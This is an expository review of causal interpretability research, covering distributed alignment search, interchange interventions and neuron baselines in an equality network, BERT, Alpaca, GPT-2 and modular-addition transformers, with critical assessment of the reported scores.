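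The results with few dimensions don't rule out that the network encodes a distance rather than a truth value. The later layers of the hand-built network read only the sum of the four neurons, which is the total absolute difference between w and x. Copying the single direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0) replaces this sum, so the intervention works on every input. The coordinate along that direction is zero when the objects match and grows with the distance between them. To tell a truth value from a distance, an experimenter would have to check whether the coordinate is about the same for all unequal pairs.

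There is also direct evidence that the hidden states retain information about the objects. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues passed 1.28 million random inputs through a trained network and looked for two inputs with identical hidden states. They repeated this ten times with different random seeds and found none. They also estimated the smallest distance between the hidden states of inputs that have the same values of both a and b, and the smallest distance between those of inputs that differ in at least one.

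| | Same values of a and b | Different values | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.085 | 0.16 | 1.9 |
| Layer 1 | 0.00057 | 0.011 | 19 |
| Layer 2 | 0.00045 | 0.012 | 27 |
| Layer 3 | 0.00033 | 0.015 | 45 |

Layer 1 brings the representations of inputs with the same relations closer together, and later layers continue this, but no layer makes them identical. The small differences that remain reflect which objects were in the input. These measurements cover whole layers, so they do not show how much of the difference lies inside the subspace for a. They do rule out a strict version of the claim, in which layer 1 discards the objects and keeps only two truth values.

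### How strong are the neuron baselines?

The hand-built network shows that the task does not require a rotated code, and ReLU may bias training toward the neuron axes. How confidently we can say that the trained network still mixes a and b across its neurons depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for a localist alignment.

Geiger and colleagues searched only windows, meaning runs of adjacent neurons. But the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their weights doesn't change the function the network computes. There are 12,870 ways to assign eight of the 16 neurons to a and the other eight to b. Two disjoint windows cover only two of these, since each variable must get either the first eight neurons or the last eight. Even if the trained network had a perfect localist alignment of this size, there would be only a 1 in 6,435 chance that its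 neurons were in an order the search could find. The hand-built network passes because Geiger placed the neurons for each pair next to each other.

The 0.60 is also doubtful because the paper's nine window scores for this task, one for each combination of algorithm and layer, appear in the same order in its table for BERT, a different network with a different task. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so at least one of the two rows is probably a copying error. Such an error might also explain why the best window in layer 3 scores 0.57 for the left relation and DAS only 0.50. A window of neurons is one of the subspaces that DAS can choose, so a successful search over subspaces of the same size should never score lower.

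The other baseline uses the learned rotation matrix to assign each neuron to a rotated coordinate. It finds the entry with the largest absolute value, assigns that entry's neuron to its coordinate, removes the row and column, and repeats until every neuron is assigned. The neurons in a group need not be adjacent, and the groups reach 0.73 for both relations in layer 1. If the window score is correct, limiting the groups to adjacent neurons lowered the score by 13 points.

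This conversion is unstable because the axes inside each subspace are arbitrary, so two runs of DAS can find the same subspace and still assign different neurons to it. A more stable rule would assign each neuron to the variable whose subspace contains the larger share of it, as measured by the diagonal of the projection matrix. The neuron groups also come from a search that optimised a different objective, and nobody adjusted them to raise their own IIA. Their score of 0.73 is therefore a lower bound on what whole neurons can achieve.

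*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* used a stronger baseline, a search that builds a group of neurons for each variable by repeatedly adding the neuron that most reduces the loss DAS minimises. The group can include neurons from anywhere in the layer. Whole neurons still generally gave lower IIA than both rotations and non-linear maps. This supports the original conclusion more strongly than the window search does, but adding neurons one at a time can miss those that are useful only in combination.

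An exhaustive search is feasible for a layer this small. Sixteen neurons have 65,536 subsets, and testing them all for *a* would take about 18 hours at the speed of the original window search. This would include groups of any size, whereas both studies limited neuron groups to the size of the subspaces or smaller, which favours rotation. In the hand-built network, one mixed direction encodes "w equals x" perfectly and no single neuron does, but a group of four neurons also encodes it perfectly. An advantage for rotation at equal size may therefore show only that the rotated description is more compact.

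The rotation angles that Geiger and colleagues report cannot show whether each variable is encoded in its own group of neurons, because a rotation matrix with large angles can still assign whole neurons to each variable. The share of each neuron that lies in each variable's subspace would be more informative. With eight dimensions for each variable, a neuron's two shares add up to 1. Shares near 0 and 1 would indicate a localist alignment, and shares near 0.5 would indicate an even mixture.

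### Replications

The table's scores are the best of three runs on training data. Using training data matters little here because choosing an eight-dimensional subspace of a 16-dimensional layer involves only 64 free parameters, far too few to memorise 640,000 swaps. Taking the best run is reasonable when the question is whether a suitable subspace exists. A more serious limitation is that the three runs varied only the rotation and used the same frozen network, so they cannot show whether another network trained on the same task would behave the same way.

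Later work partly fills this gap. Geiger and colleagues replicated the experiment with pyvene, a software library for intervening on neural networks, using a new 16-neuron network trained in Geiger's tutorial. The network reached 99.6% accuracy on its training examples after three passes and did about as well on 10,000 test examples built from new vectors. Since it still makes a few errors, we should not expect its IIA to be exactly 100%.

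The 2025 study used ten runs with different random seeds and measured IIA on 10,000 held-out swaps. It confirmed the broad pattern for rotations, with both relations easier to find in the earlier layers and the first object near 50% in every layer. In layer 1, the IIA of the best rotation with eight dimensions per variable rose gradually as the network learned the task. An alignment with the first object's identity appeared in some layers during the first half of training, most clearly in layer 3, and then faded. Training seems to make the relations easier to manipulate and the individual objects harder.

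### Same and different in vision transformers

*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) also uses a comparison of two pairs, but with images. Each image contains four coloured shapes, with one pair in the top left corner and the other elsewhere. The model has to decide whether both pairs show the same relation, either "same" or "different". Two objects are "same" if they match in shape and colour. Many animals can judge whether two objects match, but animals and children under six struggle to compare the relations in two pairs.

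Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned several vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. Two kinds of pretrained model, CLIP and DINOv2, reached at least 97% accuracy on held-out images. CLIP learns from images with captions, and DINOv2 from images alone.

In the CLIP model, attention patterns follow the order of the proposed algorithm. Patches first attend mainly to other patches of the same object, and this attention peaks in layer 3. Attention between the two objects of a pair peaks in layer 5, and attention between pairs peaks after that. This order is only suggestive, because attention patterns show where information could flow, not what the model computes from it.

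Lepori and colleagues obtained firmer evidence from interventions. Using a version of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace, they found separate subspaces for shape and colour in the early layers. When they copied one object's colour into another without changing the second object's shape, the model's answer changed accordingly. From layer 5 onwards, these swaps worked no better than chance.

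To find the relation itself, they then trained a linear probe in each layer to predict whether a pair was "same" or "different", which gave one direction in the residual stream for each judgement. To change a pair from "same" to "different", they added the "different" direction to the activations of its objects. In layer 5 this reliably changed the model's final answer, as expected if the model now treated the pair as different. As a control, they added the direction for the judgement a pair already had, which did not reliably change the answer.

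The directions work for pairs with different shapes and colours. This is more direct evidence of an abstract relation than the failed search for w in the small network. However, the comparison that produces the relation is only partly abstract. In the simpler task with a single pair, Lepori and colleagues replaced the vectors for the objects' shape or colour with artificial ones. The model could usually still judge whether the objects matched if each artificial vector was the sum of two real ones. It did less well with interpolations between real vectors, and failed with random vectors.

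After layer 5, the probe could still read the judgement almost perfectly, but adding the direction no longer had a reliable effect. The model may already have copied the information elsewhere, since the objects' patches attend almost entirely to background patches after layer 6. This differs from the feed-forward network, where all information has to pass through each layer in turn. In a transformer, a variable can stay readable at a position after the model has stopped using it there, so the experimenter has to find the right position as well as the right layer.

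These results support a linear code for "same" and "different" but don't show whether the code is distributed. If a probe's direction puts most of its weight on a few coordinates of the residual stream, changing those coordinates alone might work nearly as well.

Of the models they tested, Lepori and colleagues found working directions for the relation only in CLIP and DINOv2. A vision transformer trained from scratch on the four-object task stayed at chance, with 50.1% accuracy on test images. They added two terms to its training loss, one that pushed shape and colour into separate subspaces and one that pushed attention to move from objects to pairs to comparisons between pairs. Together these raised test accuracy to 94.1%, but neither alone raised it above 55%.

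## Word entailment in BERT and price checks in Alpaca

The equality network learned only one task. A pretrained language model already encodes a great deal about language, so any intermediate variable has to share the activations with much unrelated information. Geiger and colleagues ran their second experiment on one such model, BERT, and a later experiment extended the method to Alpaca, which has 7 billion parameters.

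### Two sentences that differ in one word

BERT's task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a premise makes a hypothesis true. The examples came from MoNLI, a dataset that Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* to study how such models combine word meaning with negation. In each example, the hypothesis repeats the premise but replaces one word with a more general or more specific one. About half of the examples contain a "not" that applies to this word.

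In one example, the premise is "A man is talking to someone in a car" and the hypothesis has "taxi" instead of "car". Not every car is a taxi, so the answer is "neutral". In another, the premise is "The people are not playing sitars" and the hypothesis has "instruments" instead of "sitars". Every sitar is an instrument, but the negation reverses the inference. People who are not playing sitars may be playing drums, so the answer should again be "neutral". The paper prints "entails" for this pair, which contradicts its own algorithm and is presumably a mistake.

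The algorithm has three steps:

1. Set the first variable to true if the premise word entails the hypothesis word.
2. Set the second variable to true if the sentences contain "not".
3. Return the first variable, reversed if the second is true.

The answer is therefore "entails" when exactly one of the two variables is true. This is the equality task with the answers swapped, except that BERT has to work out the first truth value from the meanings of two English words.

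### A perfect score at layer 9

BERT has 12 layers and represents each token, a word or part of a word, with 768 activations. Geiger and colleagues took a version already trained on general inference examples and fine-tuned it on 10,000 MoNLI examples, after which it made no mistakes on the training or test data. They then searched the vector of a special token at the start of the input, because BERT's classifier computes its answer from that token's last-layer vector.

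As before, they compared the full algorithm with two alternatives. One represents only the entailment between the words, and the other represents only the identity of one word and leaves the rest to the last step. The table gives the IIA from the best of three runs.

| Dimensions per variable | Negation and entailment, layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 | Entailment only, layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 | Word identity, layer 9 |
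|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 128 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 256 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Nearest neuron-aligned rotation | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

With 256 dimensions for each variable, or two thirds of the vector in total, the full algorithm reaches 1.00 at layer 9. At layer 7, entailment alone scores about 0.9, but adding negation lowers the score to about 0.65, perhaps because the information about "not" has not yet reached this token in a form that a rotation can separate. Entailment still scores up to 1.00 at layer 11, so BERT keeps it separate from the answer until close to the output, while the equality network merged its two relations soon after the first layer.

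These scores come from training data, which matters more here than for the equality network. A pair of 256-dimensional subspaces in a 768-dimensional layer has 3 × 256 × 256 = 196,608 free parameters, and the search used only 24,000 swaps, so some of the fit could be memorisation. The number of parameters can't fully explain the fit, because the same number gave only 0.67 at layer 7. Still, held-out scores would be better evidence.

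The comparison with neurons is weaker still. The neuron-aligned scores are the same to two decimals in all three layers. We would expect this if the swaps never changed BERT's answer, or always pushed it towards the same one, because the score would then depend only on the test pairs. These neuron groups again come from converting the learned rotation, not from a separate search. The window search tried only five starting positions, and its printed scores also appear in the table for the equality network, so they can't show whether another group of neurons would work. An exhaustive search is impractical because there are about 4 × 10⁵⁶ ways to choose 32 of the 768 neurons. The gap between 1.00 and 0.51 therefore shows that DAS found something this conversion destroys, but not that every group of neurons would fail.

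### One relation or two words

Geiger and colleagues next applied the decomposition test from the equality experiment. They froze the entailment subspace at layer 9 and searched half of its dimensions for the identity of a single word. The same search had failed completely in the equality network, but in BERT the IIA was 0.97 or 0.98. They conclude that the subspace is a "data structure" that holds the identities of two words rather than the relation between them.

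This is compatible with the perfect score for entailment. Suppose layer 9 stores "sitar" and "instrument" side by side, and a later layer computes whether one entails the other. Copying the subspace into a base with "car" and "taxi" brings both source words along, so the later layer computes entailment for "sitar" and "instrument" and gets "true". The algorithm predicts the same result because it takes the value "true" from the source. Every such swap succeeds even though layer 9 contains no truth value for entailment.

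A perfect IIA therefore means that the subspace determines the variable's value, but the network may compute that value before or after that point. The formal definition of an alignment allows this because it includes a function that translates the contents of the subspace into a value of the variable, and this function can be as complicated as the entailment relation itself. DAS never has to learn the function, because an interchange intervention copies activations without interpreting them.

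The three-step algorithm still correctly describes BERT at a coarse level, if the scores hold up on new data. But the stronger claim, that layer 9 has already reduced the two words to "entails" or "does not entail", fails.

The decomposition test also has a weakness, because a code for the hypothesis word and a code for the entailment's truth value can give the same answer. According to the paper's appendix, the swaps replaced the hypothesis word with one that is more general or more specific than the base's premise word. Suppose the base's premise word is "poodle" and the source pair is "cat" and "animal". Copying "animal" makes the entailment true because a poodle is an animal, and copying only the truth value also makes it true because a cat is an animal. This will happen often, since general words such as "animal" are usually the more general member of any pair.

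A source pair such as "animal" and "dog" would distinguish the two codes. An animal need not be a dog, so copying the source's truth value would give "false". Copying the word "dog" would instead give "true" for "poodle", since a poodle is a dog. The more such swaps the test contained, the stronger the evidence would be that the subspace holds words. Either way, a perfect IIA for entailment cannot show which code the subspace uses.

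As in the equality network, DAS missed a good subspace. Searching all of layer 9 for a 128-dimensional subspace that encodes a word's identity gave 0.93, but searching only within the 256-dimensional entailment subspace gave 0.98.

### Checking whether a price is in range

BERT was fine-tuned for its task, but in *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues studied Alpaca without training it further. Alpaca is a version of the language model LLaMA that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. It has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token.

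The instruction asks Alpaca to say yes if an item costs between two given amounts, and otherwise no. If the range is $1.30 to $8.55, the correct answer is "yes" for $3.50 and "no" for $9.50. Amounts run from $0.00 to $9.99, and the two bounds are between $2.50 and $7.50 apart, because Alpaca made too many errors when the gap was smaller or larger. Alpaca answered 85% of the prompts correctly. Wu and colleagues report that they struggled to find tasks with an intermediate step that models of this size could solve.

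They tested four algorithms, each of which solves the task perfectly:

- **Left boundary:** check whether the amount is above the lower bound, then do the rest in one step.
- **Left and right boundary:** check the amount against each bound separately, and answer "yes" if it passes both checks.
- **Mid-point distance:** compute the middle of the range, then check whether the amount lies within half the range's width of it.
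- **Bracket identity:** store the two bounds as a single variable, then check the amount against them.

In one of their examples, the base has a range of $2.50 to $7.50 and an amount of $1.50, and the source has a range of $3.50 to $8.50 and an amount of $9.50. The right answer is "no" for both, because the base fails only the lower check and the source fails only the upper one. If we copy the result of the lower check from the source into the base, both checks succeed and the algorithm answers "yes". Copying the source's whole state would still give "no", and so would copying the amount alone, because $9.50 is also outside the base's range. A subspace therefore passes only if it carries the result of the lower check without that of the upper one.

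The search covered seven layers and every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. The table gives the highest IIA at any of these sites, next to the approximate score with a random rotation.

| Algorithm | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | 0.60 |

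The two algorithms with boundary checks score 36 to 40 points above their baselines, while the other two score 10 to 12 points above theirs. The baselines differ because the swaps for the latter two change the right answer less often.

The low scores for the mid-point and the bracket apply only to the tokens that Wu and colleagues searched, which start at the amount. The prompt gives the bounds before the amount, and later tokens can access them through attention, so Alpaca doesn't need to carry the bracket forward to the searched tokens. It may well represent the bracket, or even its middle, at earlier positions.

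The boundary checks first become easy to swap around layer 10, one or two tokens after the amount. They are much harder to swap at the next few tokens, then become easier again at the last token of the prompt, where Alpaca produces its answer. Wu and colleagues infer that the model completes the checks soon after reading the amount and later copies the results to the last token. "Layer 10" is approximate because they tested only every fifth layer.

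### New ranges, prefixes and answer words

Wu and colleagues learned rotations on one kind of prompt and tested them, unchanged, on another. A subspace that works only on the prompts used to find it would be weak evidence of how Alpaca solves the task.

In one test, they learned the rotation for the lower check on a single range, $5.49 to $8.49, and then applied it to the range $2.51 to $5.51. The best IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second, about equal to Alpaca's accuracy on each. A direction that only separated prices below about $5.49 from those above it would have failed this test, because an amount such as $4.00 is below the first lower bound but above the second.

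They also put 20 irrelevant sentences before the instruction, which adds distraction and shifts every later token. The best IIA for both checks fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, while task accuracy was 0.84. Changing the answer words from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False" also gave 0.83. This change lowered IIA mostly at the last token in the top layers, where the model is probably already preparing a particular word. The lower layers seem to hold something that doesn't depend on how the answer is phrased.

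These tests make it unlikely that DAS merely found a way to push the output towards "yes" or "no". But the subspace might hold the difference between the amount and the lower bound rather than a truth value, and a later layer might check whether this difference is positive. Copying the difference would pass every test, just as copying two words did in BERT. Wu and colleagues did not look for separate components inside the subspace, so the result is closer to BERT's perfect IIA than to the decomposition that followed it.

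The experiment also does not compare rotated subspaces with neurons. Its baseline is a random rotation, which lowers the IIA for both checks from 0.83 to 0.53 at the best-studied site. A random rotation mixes all 4,096 neurons, so the lower IIA does not show whether a well-chosen set of neurons would have worked.

### Learning the size of the subspace

Trying every subspace size in Alpaca would take 4,096 separate searches at each site, so Wu and colleagues used Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation. Researchers later used Boundless DAS to look for carries in addition problems.

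The method starts by rotating the activation vector and numbering the new coordinates. Each variable gets a continuous block of them, between a lower boundary l and an upper boundary u. In place of a hard choice between copying a coordinate and leaving it alone, coordinate k has a weight

m(k) = σ((k − l)/β) × σ((u − k)/β),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. For one source, the new value of the coordinate is (1 − m) times the base's value plus m times the source's value. Since m changes smoothly with l and u, gradient descent can move the boundaries together with the rotation.

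The temperature β controls how blurred the boundaries are. Suppose a block runs from 0 to 200. At β = 50, the starting value, coordinate 150 has a weight of 0.70 and coordinate 250 has a weight of 0.27, so both get a mixture of base and source. At β = 0.1, the final value, the weights are 1 and 0 to many decimal places. Early in the search, blurring lets coordinates outside the block affect the loss, so the gradient can move the boundary. For the final test, Wu and colleagues rounded every weight to 0 or 1, which turns the operation back into an ordinary swap between subspaces.

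They examined 100 runs. In some, the block shrank to nothing, which they interpret as a sign that the site had no significant causal role for the variable. In the others, the IIA rose quickly and stayed high while the block narrowed, until each variable took up 5–10% of the representation, or about 200 to 400 of its 4,096 dimensions. However, the graph's caption defines a width of 1 as half of the representation. If the percentages were read directly from the graph, the true range is half as large, about 100 to 200 dimensions.

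Even 100 dimensions are a lot for a truth value, which can be encoded in one. Some of them may hold quantities used in the check, or the same value in several forms, and others may be unnecessary. As printed, the objective has no term that rewards a smaller subspace, so the search stops at a size that works, which may not be the smallest. Wu and colleagues also required all variables in an algorithm to have blocks of equal width. The learned size is therefore a rough upper estimate of the number of dimensions required to encode the variable.

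### What a score below 100% means

No alignment in Alpaca reaches 100%. An obvious reason is that the model makes mistakes and the algorithm never does, so the two can't fully match. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the model's task accuracy of 85% as a rough ceiling, and by that standard an alignment of 86% looks as good as possible.

In the paper's own follow-up, the best IIA for both checks is 0.88 on prompts that Alpaca answers correctly, only two points higher. If errors on the task were the only problem, it should have risen much closer to 1.00. However, a correct answer doesn't guarantee that both checks are right. When the amount is below the lower bound, the answer is "no" whatever the model computes for the upper bound, so a mistake in that check may affect the output only after a swap.

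On prompts that Alpaca gets wrong, the best IIA was 0.71. Wu and colleagues call this far above the task accuracy, which is zero on these prompts by construction, and suggest that the model uses the same mechanism and narrowly misses the right output. The right comparison is the IIA of a swap that does nothing. There are only two possible answers, so whenever a swap should change the right answer, Alpaca's original wrong answer matches the new right one. If this happens about half the time, as the random-rotation score suggests, the baseline is about 0.5. The result still supports their reading, but by about 20 points instead of 71.

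The same average can arise whether the remaining failures are scattered at random or the algorithm describes some inputs perfectly and others not at all. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, introduced a method for separating these cases. It keeps only inputs that the model answers correctly and tries swaps between every pair, in both directions. Two inputs are linked if both swaps give the answer the algorithm predicts. A greedy search then looks for large groups in which at least 98% of the possible links exist. Finally, a classifier learns to predict which group a new input belongs to, which guards against groups that exist only by chance in the sample.

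Li and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, after fine-tuning it on a logic task. The answer is "c or e", where c is true if two inequalities between input tokens both hold, and e is true if two other tokens are equal. They used DAS to search for the final answer at one site and reached an IIA of about 0.78. When they sorted the inputs into two groups, c was false in one and true in the other. They concluded that the site doesn't hold the answer and that the algorithm needs separate variables for c and e. A broader search later found e at the same site.

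A calculation shows how well this explains the score. If the site holds e, a swap gives "c from the base or e from the source". Under the algorithm, the site holds the answer, so the predicted output is "c from the source or e from the source". Each inequality holds half the time, so c is true for a quarter of the inputs.

| c in the base | c in the source | Share of swaps | Swaps that match |
|---|---|---|---|
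| false | false | 9/16 | 100% |
| true | true | 1/16 | 100% |
| false | true | 3/16 | 50% |
| true | false | 3/16 | 50% |

The total is 13/16, or 81%, close to the 0.78 that DAS found. So a mislabeled variable can produce an IIA of about 0.8 even when it is perfectly encoded. Searching further at that site would not help, because the error is in the algorithm. Li and colleagues repeated the procedure for c and found that another site, with a partial score for c, encoded only one of the two inequalities. They recovered the whole order of computation this way, starting from the answer alone.

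High scores within a group can be misleading, however. When c is true in both inputs, the answer is "true" whatever the swap does, so that group would score high even if the intervention had no effect. The same problem arises in Li and colleagues' test on Llama 3.1, where they looked for a subspace that encodes the language spoken in a city. The overall IIA was only 14.3%, but it was around 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping one English-speaking city for another should leave the answer unchanged, so these scores show little more than that the swap does no damage. The failures between languages are more informative, and they rightly conclude that the subspace doesn't represent language in general.

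A third experiment avoids this problem. Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, read ten statements about who filled which container with what, then answered a question about one of them. The algorithm under test stores the position of the relevant statement. Li and colleagues used whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation vector. Only 24% of input pairs were linked, but questions about the first three statements and the last one formed a group in which the algorithm worked. This group contains four positions, so many of its swaps should change the answer, and they did. Sorting new inputs by position alone gave an IIA of 90% within the group, and sorting them by the model's internal features raised it to 98%.

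Li and colleagues did not apply the method to MoNLI or to the price task, and most of their tests involve one variable at a time. Applied to Alpaca, the method might show that the failed swaps involve amounts within a few cents of a bound, where a small error in the copied value is enough to reverse the result of a check. The algorithm would then still stand as an account of what Alpaca does, but researchers would need to find a better subspace. If the failures instead covered a whole class of ranges, Alpaca would probably be solving those prompts in some other way.

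## Partial results in addition and number comparison

The equality, entailment and price-range algorithms use variables that are either true or false. Arithmetic also needs variables with many possible values, such as a running total, and one direction is not always enough to encode them. The best-understood case is modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12.

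### Numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons in its MLP to add two numbers modulo 113. The network quickly memorised the 30% of possible pairs used for training, but took about 10,000 passes through them to generalise to the rest, a delay known as grokking.

The trained network represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), for a few frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number. At each frequency, these two values are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and adding 1 to a moves the point around by the angle w. The attention and MLP layers then compute the coordinates of the sum:

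- cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
- sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For each candidate answer c, the output weights combine the two coordinates into

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.

Take 10 + 3 modulo 12 with k = 1, so that each step is 30 degrees. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, −0.866), and 3 is at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1). The identities give 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866 for the cosine and −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the sine. The point (0.866, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, so the answer is 1. The neighbouring answers, 0 and 2, each score 0.866.

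The sum needs both coordinates, so the smallest subspace that holds it is a plane. Suppose the base has a sum of 1, at (0.866, 0.5), and the source has a sum of 7, at (−0.866, −0.5). Copying both coordinates from the source to the base changes the sum to 7. Copying only the cosine gives (−0.866, 0.5), which is the code for 5, and copying only the sine gives the code for 11. A search restricted to one dimension would fail even though the code is regular. Within the plane, no pair of axes is special, because rotating them only changes where zero falls on the clock.

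One circle is not enough to separate 113 answers reliably, since the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network mainly uses five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Each frequency orders the numbers differently around its circle, so the closest wrong answer is different for each. For example, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 at k = 14, but its five cosines add up to only 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

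*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes two-dimensional circles like these as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. It contrasts them with neural collapse, a theory of how classifiers arrange their classes, which predicts one dimension fewer than the number of possible answers.

### Neurons grouped by frequency

Five frequencies with two coordinates each make ten directions, and Nanda and colleagues found almost exactly these ten in the weights that connect the MLP neurons to the answers. When they projected the activations onto each direction, the predicted cosine or sine of the sum explained 93% to 98% of the variance. Keeping only the ten directions halved the network's already tiny loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess. These interventions show that the network depends on the ten-dimensional subspace, but they are not interchange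 interventions, which would replace one sum with another.

Most neurons mainly combine those of these directions that share a single frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), a simple polynomial in sines and cosines of one frequency explains more than 85% of the variance. In the group of 44 such neurons for frequency k = 14, the output weights consist almost entirely of the cosine and sine of that frequency. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the computation is "mostly aligned with the neuron basis".

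That is accurate for the frequencies, but not for the two coordinates within each frequency. An experimenter could replace most of the k = 14 component by copying whole neurons, but replacing only its cosine would require a direction that mixes neurons in the group. The high-level variable "a + b modulo 113" spans all five groups, so copying one group would leave the other four with the old sum.

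Single neurons also respond to more than the sum a + b. Nanda and colleagues replaced the activity of the 433 neurons with the fitted polynomials, and the loss rose by only 3%. The loss fell by 77% when they kept only the terms that depend on a + b at the key frequencies. The other terms in each neuron are therefore mostly noise for this task, and the output weights have to cancel them by combining neurons.

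### One circle, more than one algorithm

A small construction shows how this cancellation can work. It follows an algorithm that *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found in networks trained to add modulo 59. The trigonometric method above, called the Clock algorithm in the paper, has to multiply functions of the two inputs, which attention can do. In a transformer with constant attention, the paper instead found the Pizza algorithm, which adds the two points on the circle and then takes absolute values.

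For 10 + 3 modulo 12, the two points add up to X = 0.5 and Y = 0.134. We can compute two new coordinates:

- |X| − |Y| = 0.366
- (|X + Y| − |X − Y|) / √2 = 0.190

The point (0.366, 0.190) is at about 27 degrees, and the closest number on the clock face is 1, at 30 degrees. Each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the whole construction takes eight. Two fixed weighted sums of the eight activations give the two coordinates of the answer, though no single neuron holds either one.

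The length of the resulting vector depends on how far apart the inputs are, and at frequency w it is roughly proportional to |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. If the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, like 1 and 7 on a clock face, their points add to zero and the vector no longer encodes a + b. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network was right on 32.8% of inputs with one circle and 91.4% with three, while the Clock network reached 100% with three. When they isolated each circle in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its outputs and the Clock formula about 75%.

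Both networks place the input numbers on circles, so finding the right plane does not show which algorithm a network uses. The algorithm also affects what an interchange intervention copies. In the Pizza network, the angle of the activation vector in the sum's plane corresponds to the high-level variable, but the vector's length carries some information about the difference between the inputs. Copying the vector from a source run copies that information too, and the length changes the network's confidence in its answer.

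Researchers disagree about whether the Clock and the Pizza are two algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that networks with constant and with trainable attention use the same algorithm and geometrically equivalent representations. They treated all the neurons that belong to a representation as one object and compared hundreds of circuits this way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also groups neurons by frequency, and describes both types of network as carrying out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Each group narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the correct answer is the one on which the groups agree. For a group with frequency k = 15 in addition modulo 59, the spacing is 59/15, or about 4. At this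 level of description the Clock and the Pizza are the same, although their neurons compute different functions. For both, the natural unit of analysis is a group of neurons.

Even a regular group can look disordered if the experimenter describes the inputs wrongly. Earlier work on modular multiplication found that networks used nearly all frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the choice of Fourier transform. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. When the paper describes the inputs by their exponents, a few frequencies are enough and the neurons again form clean groups. The activations are the same in both analyses. Rotating the layer would not have fixed the first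 analysis, because the error was in how it described the inputs.

### Carries in written addition

Ordinary addition works column by column, with the carry as the variable that connects the columns. Each column's total is the sum of its digits and the incoming carry. The last digit of the total goes into the answer, and the outgoing carry is 1 if the total is at least 10 and 0 otherwise. Since a carry has only two values, a single direction would be enough to hold it.

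*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) looked for carries in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model, as it worked through sums in writing. It compared the model after supervised fine-tuning with the finished version, which was also trained on preferences and with reinforcement learning. At the end of the prompt, linear probes predicted the incoming carry with an average accuracy of 71% in the fine-tuned version and 74% in the finished one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. But pushing the activations along the probe's direction favoured the answer with the opposite carry no more than random pushes of the same size did.

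Dalton then used Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace as well as the rotation. Each pair of four-digit sums had opposite carries into the tens or hundreds column. To isolate the carry, Dalton matched the answer digit in the column before it and chose sums in which the swap would change only one digit of the answer. A pair of this kind is

- base: 1242 + 2133 = 3375
- source: 4617 + 3258 = 7875.

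Both answers end in 5, but only the source carries a 1 into the tens column. If we copy the carry into the base, the answer should become 3385.

The search covered four layers and two positions in the written working, with 1,024 pairs for training and 256 for choosing among the results. For both versions of the model, it selected layer 7 at the position immediately before the model works out the target column. The table shows how the selected interventions performed on these 256 pairs and on 64 held-out pairs.

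| | After fine-tuning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions in the learned region, out of 4,096 | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| Predicted answer, pairs used for selection | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Predicted answer, held-out pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Target digit changed, held-out pairs | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits preserved, held-out pairs | 62.5% | 90.3% |

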